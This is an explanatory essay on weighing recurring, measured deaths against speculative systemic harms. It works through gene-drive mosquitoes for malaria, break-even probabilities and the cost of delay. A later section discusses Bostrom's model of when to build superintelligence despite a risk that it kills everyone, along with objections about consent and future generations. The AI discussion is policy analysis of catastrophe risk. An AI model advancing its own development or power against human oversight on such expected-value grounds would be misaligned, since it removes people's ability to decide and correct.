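# Weighing Known Deaths Against Speculative Systemic Risks in Policy

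## The choice and its main example: malaria and gene-drive mosquitoes

Governments sometimes consider a policy that would prevent deaths that occur every year but might also cause widespread, irreversible harm, with a probability nobody can measure. Replacing coal plants with nuclear reactors is a familiar example. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people coal smoke kills in a year, whereas estimates of the worst reactor accident rely largely on models. Supporters and opponents of such a policy may agree on most of the facts and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they weigh known deaths against speculative harm differently.

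Known deaths are deaths from an established cause that recur at a measured rate. Avertable deaths are the known deaths that the policy would prevent, compared with what would happen without it. There are nearly always fewer avertable deaths than known deaths, since no remedy prevents every death and other remedies would prevent some of them anyway. A speculative systemic risk is a possible harm that would spread through a whole system, such as an ecosystem, an economy or humanity, and whose probability is estimated from arguments or models, not past frequencies. "Speculative" describes the evidence and does not mean that the harm is unlikely.

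### Kinds of unknown, kinds of harm, kinds of victim

Economists have separated risk from uncertainty since Frank Knight published *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* in 1921. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their odds, as a casino does and a life insurer very nearly does. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for estimating their odds. Later writers on technology added ignorance, where the list of outcomes is incomplete. When chemists put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930, nobody had thought of the danger to the ozone layer, and the mechanism stayed unknown until 1974. Further study can turn uncertainty into something closer to risk, but it is hard to know how much ignorance remains, because nobody can count the outcomes they haven't thought of.

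A harm is systemic when it spreads from the part of a system it first affects to other parts through the links between them. The damage depends on those links at least as much as on the size of the first event. A batch of faulty bed nets harms only the people who sleep under them, but a bank failure can bring down banks that never lent to the failed bank's customers. Systemic harms are not always permanent, since economies recover from panics, and a death is permanent even when it has no systemic effects. People worry most about harms that are both systemic and permanent.

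The victims also differ in how much anyone knows about them. Identified persons are particular people known to be in danger, such as a miner trapped underground. Statistical persons are known to the decision-maker only as an expected number. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in a 1968 essay on the value of saving a life. Nearly everyone a malaria policy would save is a statistical person, because no one can say beforehand which child will catch a fatal infection. The possible victims of an ecological disaster are statistical persons too, but nobody can state their expected number.

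### The toll of malaria

Malaria is a parasitic disease that female *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from person to person. The *World malaria report 2026*, which the World Health Organization (WHO) published in December, estimates that there were 287 million cases and 634,000 deaths in 2025. Children under five accounted for 464,000 of the deaths, or 73%, according to the WHO summary carried by allAfrica (2026). That is roughly 1,270 children a day. Africa had 95% of the deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Malaria deaths climb to 634,000 as funding falls short* (2026).

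These figures are estimates, since most people who die of malaria die where no doctor certifies the cause. For the African countries with the heaviest burden, statisticians take the total number of deaths under five from household surveys and censuses. They divide it among causes using a model built largely on verbal autopsies, which are interviews in which relatives describe the dead person's symptoms. They then infer malaria deaths at older ages from malaria deaths under five and the local intensity of transmission. In countries with less malaria and better clinics, they estimate cases from clinic reports, correct for patients who never reached a clinic, and multiply by the share of cases that are usually fatal. They rely on registered deaths only where death registration is good.

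The method leaves a margin of error of tens of thousands of deaths. Santhosh (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*, that deaths rose by about 6,000 from 2024 to 2025, but that increase is under one percent and too small to be sure of. There is no doubt, however, about the order of magnitude, or that the deaths will recur. In Knight's terms, next year's toll is close to a pure risk.

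The WHO credits existing malaria prevention and control with averting 15 million deaths since 2000, and vaccines are reaching children in 25 countries. But incidence rose from 59 to 64.2 cases per 1,000 people at risk between 2015 and 2025, and the US$3.55 billion available in 2025 met only 38% of the estimated need. This stalled progress is largely why people are interested in a new kind of tool.

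### How a gene drive works

An animal with one copy of an altered gene normally passes it to half its offspring, so an alteration that gives no advantage stays about as common as when it arrived. A gene drive is a genetic change built to be inherited by nearly all offspring, so it spreads through a wild population even when it doesn't benefit its carriers. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) gives the inheritance rate as more than 90 percent.

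Most current designs use CRISPR, a system that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The steps are these:

1. Researchers insert a package of genes into one mosquito chromosome. It contains the instructions for a cutting enzyme, Cas9, and for a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to one particular site.
2. The modified mosquito mates with a wild one. Their offspring inherit one chromosome with the package and one without it.
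3. In the cells that will become the offspring's eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the unmodified chromosome at the matching site.
4. The cell repairs the break by copying from the other chromosome, and in doing so it copies the whole package. Both chromosomes now have it.
5. Nearly every egg or sperm therefore carries the package, and the process repeats in the next generation.

Let *q* be the drive's share of all copies of the target gene in the population, and *t* the share of offspring that inherit the drive from a parent born with one copy. If mating is random and the drive doesn't reduce its carriers' fitness, its share in the next generation is *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*t*. Under ordinary inheritance *t* is 0.5 and this equals *q*, so the drive's share stays constant. With *t* at 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% passes 50% in the seventh generation and 99% in the tenth. *Anopheles* mosquitoes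 can go through that many generations in a year. Spread in the wild would be slower, because mosquitoes do not mate at random across a continent and most drives reduce their carriers' fitness somewhat.

One of the two aims of developing gene drives is population suppression, which means reducing the number of mosquitoes. The best-studied version disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that females need to develop normally. A female with one disrupted copy can still breed and pass the drive on, but a female with two disrupted copies can neither bite nor lay eggs. As the drive becomes common, more females are born with two disrupted copies and the population shrinks. In laboratory cages of *Anopheles gambiae*, the main African carrier of malaria, this drive spread rapidly and suppressed the population.

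Population modification, also called replacement, leaves the mosquitoes in place and makes them unable to transmit the parasite. The drive spreads an added gene that blocks the parasite's development inside the insect. In allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026), Dickson Lwetoijera of Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute described this as the goal of the Transmission Zero project.

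Gene drives are easy to confuse with modified mosquitoes that die out by themselves. *Mosquitoes are a choice* (Rosen 2026) describes a strain from the British-founded company Oxitec with a gene that kills female offspring and passes through males for a few generations before it vanishes. Oxitec's releases cut wild populations of *Aedes aegypti*, which spreads dengue, by 80 percent in the Cayman Islands and by about 95 percent in a Brazilian trial, but the company has to keep releasing insects to keep the numbers down. A working gene drive doesn't need repeated releases, which makes it cheap for poor countries with huge rural areas but also hard to recall.

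Even a drive that worked perfectly would avert fewer than the 634,000 deaths in the WHO's estimate. A drive in *An. gambiae* would not stop other carriers, such as *Anopheles stephensi*, an invasive species that thrives in cities and that health authorities have detected in nine African countries since 2015. Vaccines and nets would also prevent some of the deaths that a drive would.

### The harms feared, and the evidence

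The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) examined gene-drive insects because they might spread, persist and cause irreversible effects on ecosystems. Nobody has yet run a field trial of a gene drive, so the evidence comes from modelling, cage experiments and the record of other interventions. The most systematic effort is a problem formulation, the opening step of an environmental risk assessment, for simulated releases of the *doublesex* drive in West Africa. It lists eight potentially harmful effects and 46 plausible pathways to them.

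*Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* includes a group of possible harms through the food web, in which predators deprived of *An. gambiae* would eat more of some species that people value. The researchers thought this most relevant in water, where the larvae and pupae may be a more significant food than adult mosquitoes are on land. *Exploring gene drive mosquito interactions in the food web*, from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, reports that spiders ate more gene-drive mosquitoes than wild ones and matured faster, which suggests that the modified insects are about as nourishing and easier to catch. The network favours the research. The result is reassuring about predators that eat modified mosquitoes, but it doesn't address what happens when a suppression drive has removed the mosquitoes. A modification drive would largely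 avoid this worry, since the mosquitoes stay.

Another species might also replace *An. gambiae*. Target Malaria (2021), the non-profit consortium developing drives for Africa, argued that this is unlikely to increase malaria because *An. gambiae* is such an efficient carrier that a replacement could hardly undo the whole gain. The argument is reasonable for malaria, but it is a developer's judgement about its own product, and Target Malaria was still studying the question when it published the factsheet.

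Spread across borders differs from the other concerns because its mechanism is known. Mosquitoes cross borders on the wind and in vehicles, and gene drives are designed to spread, so a release by one government is in effect a release in its neighbours' territory. It is uncertain whether any damage would spread with the drive. The GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *What hazards are associated with gene drives?* lists who would have to consent beforehand as one of the open questions.

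Resistance to a drive could arise in the mosquito or in the parasite. Sometimes a mosquito cell repairs the cut by joining the broken ends instead of copying the package, which leaves a small error. If the gene still works, the guide molecule no longer recognises the site and that mosquito's descendants are immune to the drive. Under a suppression drive such mosquitoes leave far more offspring than the others, so the immune version spreads. Developers chose *doublesex* partly because the target sequence hardly varies in nature, which suggests that most errors there break the gene. But test cages hold only hundreds of mosquitoes, and a mutation too rare to appear in them may well appear among billions. Under a modification drive, the parasite might also evolve to survive the blocking gene. Mosquitoes and parasites have both evolved resistance to earlier malaria controls. Resistance to at least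 one insecticide is confirmed in 49 countries, and partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main treatment, is confirmed or suspected in ten African countries.

Resistance could let malaria return to people who had lost their immunity. Repeated infection gives people in high-transmission areas partial protection by adulthood, which is why so many of the dead are small children. If a drive stopped transmission for fifteen years and then failed, a whole generation would be exposed to the parasite without that protection. Something similar happened without a gene drive in the highlands of Madagascar, where malaria came back in the 1980s after control had lapsed. It killed adults as well as children, tens of thousands of people by common estimates. This harm has the best historical evidence of any on the list. Governments could limit it by keeping up surveillance and stocks of drugs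 and nets, but that is a weak assurance when funding is at 38% of need.

Of these mechanisms, only a failed drive followed by a badly handled resurgence leads in any obvious way to a catastrophe on the scale of malaria itself. Critics would answer that the list includes only pathways someone has imagined. GeneConvene records that some stakeholders doubt risk assessment can estimate long-term effects at all. This objection is an argument from ignorance in the technical sense, and further experiments on spiders cannot settle it.

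### Where decisions stand

No developer has reported releasing a gene-drive mosquito outdoors. In November 2026, the science news site SciDev.Net still described the research as "nearing Africa" in *Malaria control*. The modified mosquitoes released in Africa so far had no gene drive. In the best-known release, Target Malaria's team released sterile males in the village of Bana, Burkina Faso, on 1 July 2019. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* records this release as the continent's first.

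For the next stage, the team had a strain whose males father almost only sons. Males do not bite, and without a gene drive the trait fades from the population. According to Target Malaria, the national biosafety and environmental agencies responded favourably in July 2025, an ethics committee approved, and the villages concerned agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, *Science*). A week later the authorities sealed the laboratories. The research ministry then ended all the project's activities in the country and ordered the remaining samples destroyed (APAnews, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*).

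Accounts of the government's reason differ. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, found no reason in the ministry's announcement. Kupferschmidt described a disinformation campaign and a raid on the research facilities, after which the government cited a lack of public support. The insects involved could not have spread through the wild population, so the fears about gene drives applied only to what Target Malaria hoped to do later.

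Two months later, the question came before the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. Its congress in Abu Dhabi considered two motions. One was a general policy on synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms and their genetic material. The draft of the other, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, would have had members refuse any release of modified wild organisms that can reproduce in nature, including gene-drive organisms, until a later congress decided otherwise. The sponsors argued that such engineering is "irreversible" and has "unforeseeable impacts". An alternative passage in the draft acknowledged possible benefits to public health, but the draft gave no figure for deaths from any disease.

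Members adopted the policy on 14 October 2025, with 88% in favour according to *Innovation Wins* (2025) by Revive & Restore, which campaigned for it. IUCN (2025) presents the policy as neither for nor against the technology. The policy provides for case-by-case decisions and recognises "unintended ecological cascades" among the risks. The moratorium failed the next day, after members had accepted five amendments to it. *Summary of the 2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress* (Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues, 2025) reports that members "narrowly rejected" it but gives no count, and IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists it only as "Not approved". The only published margin is one vote, reported by Beyond GM, a campaign group on the losing side, in GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025).

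Neither vote binds any state. Governments can now cite the framework to support going ahead, or the close vote to support holding back. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth, which had supported a moratorium, told Grist that there is no evidence the technology "could be safe". In Tanzania, researchers meeting in Arusha in June 2026 endorsed gene-drive mosquitoes as a promising tool for eliminating malaria. In Burkina Faso, the project that had come furthest toward field trials remains closed.

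## Expected deaths: how likely must the disaster be?

Nobody can measure the probability that a gene drive would cause a disaster, but a government can work out how likely the disaster would have to be for the policy to kill more people, on average, than it saved. It can then ask whether anyone has good reason to think the disaster is that likely.

### The break-even probability

The calculation counts every death equally, whoever dies and whatever the cause. Its unit is the expected death: the number of deaths in an outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths. The calculation needs four quantities:

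- *D*, the number of known deaths each year
- *a*, the share of them that the policy would avert
- *T*, the number of years for which it would avert them
- *H*, the number of deaths in the disaster

Let *p* be the probability that the policy causes the disaster. Without the policy, *DT* people die of the known cause over the period. With the policy, (1 − *a*)*DT* people die of the known cause, and the disaster adds *pH* expected deaths. The two totals are equal when *pH* = *aDT*, so the break-even probability is *aDT*/*H*. The policy reduces expected deaths if *p* is below this value and increases them if *p* is above it.

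For malaria, *D* is 634,000. Suppose that a gene drive would avert half of those deaths each year for ten years, or 3.17 million in total. This is a generous assumption for an untested tool. All malaria control has averted 15 million deaths since 2000, or about 600,000 a year, and the drive would have to avert another 317,000 a year.

If the disaster would kill 100 million people, the break-even probability is 3.17 million divided by 100 million, or about 3.2%. That is as many people as malaria would kill in 158 years at the present rate. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the break-even probability is 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,500.

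The probability *p* covers only the risk that the policy adds, since a disaster that would happen anyway is no reason to refuse the policy. It also covers all future years. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 3% over thirty years, just under 3.2%. This matters for gene drives because the modified genes could remain in the wild long after the drive stopped preventing malaria.

Disasters come in many sizes, and the same test works if *pH* is summed over all of them. Suppose a drive carried a 1% chance of killing 10 million people and a 0.1% chance of killing 1 billion. The expected deaths would be 100,000 plus 1 million, or 1.1 million, well short of 3.17 million. Most of the total comes from the less likely disaster, so an estimate that leaves out the worst cases can be badly wrong even if it gets the others right.

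The formula assumes the drive would keep preventing malaria deaths even if the disaster happened. If the disaster cancelled the whole benefit, the break-even probability would be *aDT*/(*H* + *aDT*), which lowers the first result from 3.2% to 3.1%. The correction is small here because the disaster would kill far more people than the drive would save.

### The implied weight of a refusal

Some people would refuse the policy even though they accept a probability below the break-even point. Let *w* be the weight they give one known death relative to one death in the disaster. On this benchmark, refusing makes sense only if *w* × *aDT* is no greater than *pH*. The implied weight is the largest *w* that meets this condition, *pH*/*aDT*.

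If an official believes the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths, compared with 3.17 million averted. An official who refuses is therefore treating a child's death from malaria as at most 1/32 as important as a death in the disaster (100,000 divided by 3.17 million).

The implied weight is the accepted probability divided by the break-even probability. An official who thought the disaster had a 5% chance could refuse and still count all deaths equally, because the implied weight would be above 1. By the same calculation, someone who released the drive while believing there was a 10% chance of 100 million deaths would be counting each known death at least three times as heavily as a death in the disaster.

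An implied weight doesn't reveal the motive for a decision. An official with an implied weight of 1/32 may care less about distant children, may think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or may put the chance of disaster at 0.1% in a meeting while privately fearing it is closer to 5%. No one can calculate an implied weight for a person who gives no probability. Dana Perls's remark that there is no evidence gene drives could be safe, for example, is compatible with almost any value of *p*. Still, to refuse while counting deaths equally, a person who gives no probability would need to believe that the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people is 3.2% or more.

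### What moves the threshold

The break-even probability is proportional to *a*, *D* and *T* and inversely proportional to *H*. The table gives it for several combinations, with *D* fixed at 634,000.

| Share averted and period | Deaths averted | Disaster kills 1 million | Disaster kills 100 million | Disaster kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for 3 years | 190,000 | 19% | 0.19% | 0.0024% |
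| 10% for 10 years | 634,000 | 63% | 0.63% | 0.0079% |
| 50% for 10 years | 3.17 million | any | 3.2% | 0.040% |
| 50% for 30 years | 9.51 million | any | 9.5% | 0.12% |

"Any" means that the policy would save more lives than the disaster would take, even if the disaster were certain. Estimates of the deaths averted differ by a factor of 50 between the most pessimistic and most optimistic views of the drive, while estimates of the disaster's size differ by a factor of 8,000 and have the least evidence behind them. The drive's effectiveness is therefore the less important number to argue about, unless people already agree on roughly how bad the worst case would be.

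The column for 1 million deaths applies to a resurgence of malaria among people who have lost their immunity. A drive that averted half of all malaria deaths for fifteen years and then failed would have averted about 4.75 million deaths. The resurgence would have to kill more people than that, beyond the ordinary toll, to cancel the gain. The resurgence in Madagascar killed tens of thousands. Africa is far larger, but the comparison suggests that this harm, the best documented on the list, justifies preparing for the drive to fail but not refusing to use it.

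*D* may also change over time. Santhosh reported 9 million more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and known deaths may rise if funding falls further. Better vaccines or other remedies could reduce them, which would weaken the case for the drive. If malaria deaths would fall by 10% a year without the drive, a drive that averted half of them for ten years would save 2.06 million people instead of 3.17 million, and the break-even probability for a disaster of 100 million deaths would drop to 2.1%.

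### Life-years and harms other than death

Counting deaths gives the death of a two-year-old the same weight as the death of an eighty-year-old, so many health economists count years of life lost instead. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so a person picked at random has roughly 40 years left. A disaster that killed people of all ages would take about that many years per death. Of the people malaria kills, 73% are under five. If a child under five would otherwise have lived another 60 years and an older victim another 40, the average malaria death takes about 55 years of life.

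Each malaria death then counts about 1.4 times as much as a death in the disaster, and the break-even probability for 100 million deaths rises from 3.2% to 4.3%. The change favours the drive, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about *H*. It also depends on a moral choice about which life expectancy to use. If planners use each country's actual life expectancy, a child's death in a poor country counts for less because people there die younger. Using one life table for everyone avoids this.

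Life-years also correct a flaw in counting deaths over long periods. A policy that saves a child from malaria postpones that child's death by some decades rather than preventing it for ever. The distinction hardly matters over ten years, but it matters a great deal for a policy that would change how long everyone lives.

The benefits also include preventing illness. According to the WHO release on allAfrica, malaria control has averted 2.5 billion cases since 2000. If the drive halved the 287 million cases a year for ten years, it would prevent 1.4 billion. Counting 1,000 cases as equal to one death would add 1.4 million to the 3.17 million deaths averted and raise the break-even probability to 4.6%.

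Damage to ecosystems counts against the drive, but there is no agreed exchange rate between lost species and lost lives. We can still calculate how bad the damage would need to be to justify refusing the drive. If the disaster has a 1% probability, someone who refuses the drive while counting malaria deaths at full weight must regard the disaster as at least as bad as 317 million deaths. Some people who value wild nature for its own sake might accept that for the collapse of a whole region's food web, but it would be hard to defend for the loss of one mosquito species. If the loss of the mosquito itself seems bad, its value should be subtracted from the benefit in full, without multiplying by *p*, because that loss is an intended result of a suppression drive.

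### What a year of waiting costs

Governments can usually wait and learn more about a technology instead of choosing between releasing it today and giving it up forever. If the policy is ready, waiting *t* years results in *aDt* additional deaths. In the malaria example, that is 317,000 deaths a year, or almost 870 a day.

Waiting saves lives overall only if it lowers the expected deaths from the disaster by more than the number of deaths the delay causes. With *H* at 100 million, one year of delay must cut *p* by about 0.32 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.68%. The initial risk therefore limits how long a delay can be justified. If *p* starts at only 0.1%, research that eliminated the risk entirely would save 100,000 expected lives, fewer than four months of delay would cause to be lost. A long delay makes sense only for someone who thinks that the risk is substantial and that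 research can reduce it.

Research can reduce expected deaths by making the policy safer or by revealing that it is dangerous, in which case the government drops it. Suppose that *p* is 2% and that a one-year trial would detect half of the drives that would cause a disaster. Suppose too that the ten-year period ends on a fixed date, so a year's delay leaves nine years of benefit. Releasing at once saves 3.17 million people and causes 2 million expected deaths, a net gain of 1.17 million lives. Waiting for the trial reduces expected deaths from the disaster to 1 million and raises the net gain to about 1.82 million. If *p* were 0.2%, the same trial would reduce the net gain by about 220,000 lives.

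If the trial also wrongly found one safe drive in ten to be dangerous, the government would sometimes abandon a policy that would have worked. In the example with *p* at 2%, the expected loss from these false alarms would be about 280,000 lives, nearly as many as from another year of delay. A quick trial could therefore still lead to many deaths if regulators can't interpret its results.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action is irreversible and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. This applies to gene drives, which are harder to recall than bed nets, but the deaths that occur during the wait are also irreversible.

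Waiting costs no lives while no drive is ready for release, so laboratory work and computer modelling can go on until then without harm. After that, the number of lives lost depends on why the benefit ends after *T* years. If better vaccines will replace the drive on a fixed date, each year of delay loses a year of benefit. If the drive would stop working ten years after release, whenever that was, delay would mostly shift the benefit to later children, and the total number saved would hardly change unless malaria was already declining.

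### The extreme case: when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same kind of reasoning to deaths from all causes. Some researchers think that building superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone, and others would ban it at a much lower level of risk. Bostrom objects that going without it isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, rather than the usual Russian roulette.

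In his simplest model, Bostrom compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that constant rate, a person would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

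The general formula allows for differences in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if *x* is less than 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀). If life afterwards were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, for instance because ageing proved hard to stop, the threshold would be 33.3%.

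This is the break-even probability for a disaster that cancels the benefit, with a gain of 1,360 years per person and a loss of 40. The number of people drops out because the same people stand to gain and to lose. The threshold is much lower in the malaria case because the children who would be saved are a small minority of those the worst disaster would kill.

It matters just as much whether we count deaths or years of life. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. Measured in deaths, averting all of them would justify a risk of no more than 7.8% of killing all 8 billion people. The 97% threshold depends on the 1,400 years, which are as speculative as the disaster. We know how many people die each day, but we have no evidence from past frequencies that superintelligence would prevent those deaths, so the equivalent of *a* in the malaria example is also a guess.

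Bostrom's threshold depends heavily on how much distant years are worth. When he discounts future life-years at 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. By his formula, the threshold for launching now or never then falls from 97% to 44%. He also considers a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about seventy adds little. This view would favour waiting considerably longer, since the young would have a normal lifespan to lose and the old would have little to gain. He rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and the extra years he has in mind would not.

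### How long to delay a launch

In a fuller model, safety research lowers the launch's risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion each year, at a continuous rate *r*, while people go on dying at the rate *m*₀. Each year of waiting reduces the risk by about *r* times its current level but exposes people to another year of ordinary mortality. The best time to launch is when these effects balance, which happens once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The table gives that level and the delays Bostrom calculates.

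| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If the research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait and the launch is no safer. If it achieves a lot, the necessary work is soon finished. Long delays are favoured between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and the research is useful but slow.

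Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. He expects it to speed up once developers have a finished system to test, and to slow down again after they solve the easier problems. A pause is therefore most useful when the system is first ready to test, and in most of his scenarios it should last from a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests and finds that, when they are available, the best plan is to launch soon if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

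All of this depends on *r*, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a regulator who must set limits on danger and on delay before learning how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, which uses judgements from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A delay of at most one year can keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling of around 1% only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Similarly, for gene drives, the number of deaths from a year's delay is fairly well known, but how far a year of ecological research would lower *p* is uncertain.

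### Limits of the model and replies to it

Bostrom acknowledges several limits of his model. It counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves out possibilities such as digital minds with moral status. It also assumes that one decision-maker can choose the launch date, whereas an attempt to impose a pause might push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A gain in life expectancy is one reason to launch, but it does not show that the risk is acceptable.

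The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers are not enough. He argues that researchers are responsible for which question they answer first, and that policymakers will read the paper as a case for speed. His more substantive objection concerns what people want, which the model assumes is length and quality of life for themselves. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. They may also want their families, their culture or humanity to continue, and a gain in expected life-years doesn't compensate them for putting those at risk.

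Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A patient can decide to have risky surgery, but a developer who launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, not unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Calculating expected deaths cannot settle this question, because the result is the same whoever makes the decision. The issue is sharper for gene drives, because some of the people put at risk would not benefit.

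A reader on the forum where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that one can assess how a choice would affect a person's interests without claiming the right to make it, and that he did not think the existing-people view was correct all things considered. Another reader pointed out that the model has no outcome worse than death, although a small group in control of superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such an outcome would lower the threshold, as ecological damage does for gene drives.

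Others asked why the main comparison leaves out other routes to longer life. Bostrom examines a case in which ordinary medicine sharply reduces mortality and finds that the best delays become longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely that case is. As with malaria vaccines, the better the alternatives, the fewer deaths the risky policy would avert.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A forum commenter pointed out that the model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance of killing everyone as to the certainty of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that unequal outcomes may matter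 in themselves. A total of expected life-years leaves out both considerations.

### Existing people and future generations

The choice to count only existing people matters more than any of the other assumptions. A person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, who in Bostrom's version are the people alive now. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we do. On an impersonal view, the loss from a disaster that kills everyone includes all the generations that would have followed.

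Counting future generations favors a longer delay. When an individual dies while waiting for superintelligence, other people are born and humanity goes on, so the long-term future is mostly intact. The threat to that future during the wait is the risk that humanity dies out from some other cause, which is far smaller than the individual risk of death, 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model. Suppose that the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, that a successful launch would end it, and that almost all value lies in the long-term future. If safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 0.9%, instead of the 19% that is best when only the individual risk counts. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 29 years.

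Even partial concern for future generations can also delay the launch considerably. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the launch moved from 8 months to 11 years away, and their life expectancy was still about 1,000 years. This method is crude because it fixes the sacrifice in advance instead of deriving it from a weight on future people, but it does show that the case for a quick launch is fragile. Waiting much longer than the best date for existing people shortens their life expectancy fairly little and removes most of the risk.

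Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view and reached extreme conclusions in the other direction. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives or more. That implies a future of at least 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion. If extinction means losing that many lives, the break-even probability for the gene drive in the malaria example drops from 0.04% to about three in ten billion. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking this claim literally, and he thinks the worry applies even more to the 2026 paper.

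Counting future generations reverses the comparison only if the disaster is permanent. The children saved from malaria will have children, and so would the victims of a disaster that left billions of survivors. Counting descendants therefore adds to both sides in roughly the same proportion, and the 3.2% threshold for 100 million deaths hardly changes. A reversal requires a real chance that a modified mosquito would end humanity, and there is no obvious way for that to happen through the pathways that risk assessors have identified for gene drives.

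With stakes of 10¹⁶ lives, though, even a very small chance of disaster is enough to justify caution, and no evidence can show whether a probability is above or below three in ten billion. The argument for caution then depends entirely on how seriously one takes the speculative threat. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes what this means for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading threat to humanity's survival this century, so doubts about how likely such threats are may make poverty and global health more attractive causes by comparison.

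Ethicists have long disagreed about whether possible people should count at all. The main objection to person-affecting views is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. If a policy leads to a poorer world with different people whose lives are still worth living, it has made none of them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, there is then nothing wrong with creating someone whose life is barely good instead of a different person whose life would be wonderful. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* reports that a growing number of philosophers accept this verdict, while others have developed wider versions of the view that avoid it. It then develops a new dilemma for such views from the same problem.

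An analysis can also give future people any weight between none and full. If each of the 10¹⁶ possible future people counted for one millionth as much as a person alive now, their loss would add the equivalent of 10 billion deaths to the 8 billion in an extinction. The break-even probability for the gene drive would then be 0.018%, a little under half of what it is when only existing people count.

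## Insensitivity to the number of deaths

The break-even calculation gives the last of 100 million deaths the same weight as the first, but most people don't react to large numbers that way. Scope insensitivity means that people's concern about a problem, or the value they place on a remedy, rises much less than in proportion to the number of people affected. Writers use the term for four different findings. People offer almost the same amount of money to save few lives or many. They value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are in danger. They sometimes give less help when there are more victims. And they judge a problem to be less harmful after learning how common it is. The evidence is much better for some of these findings than for others, and they don't all shift the choice about a gene drive in the same direction.

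### Paying the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000

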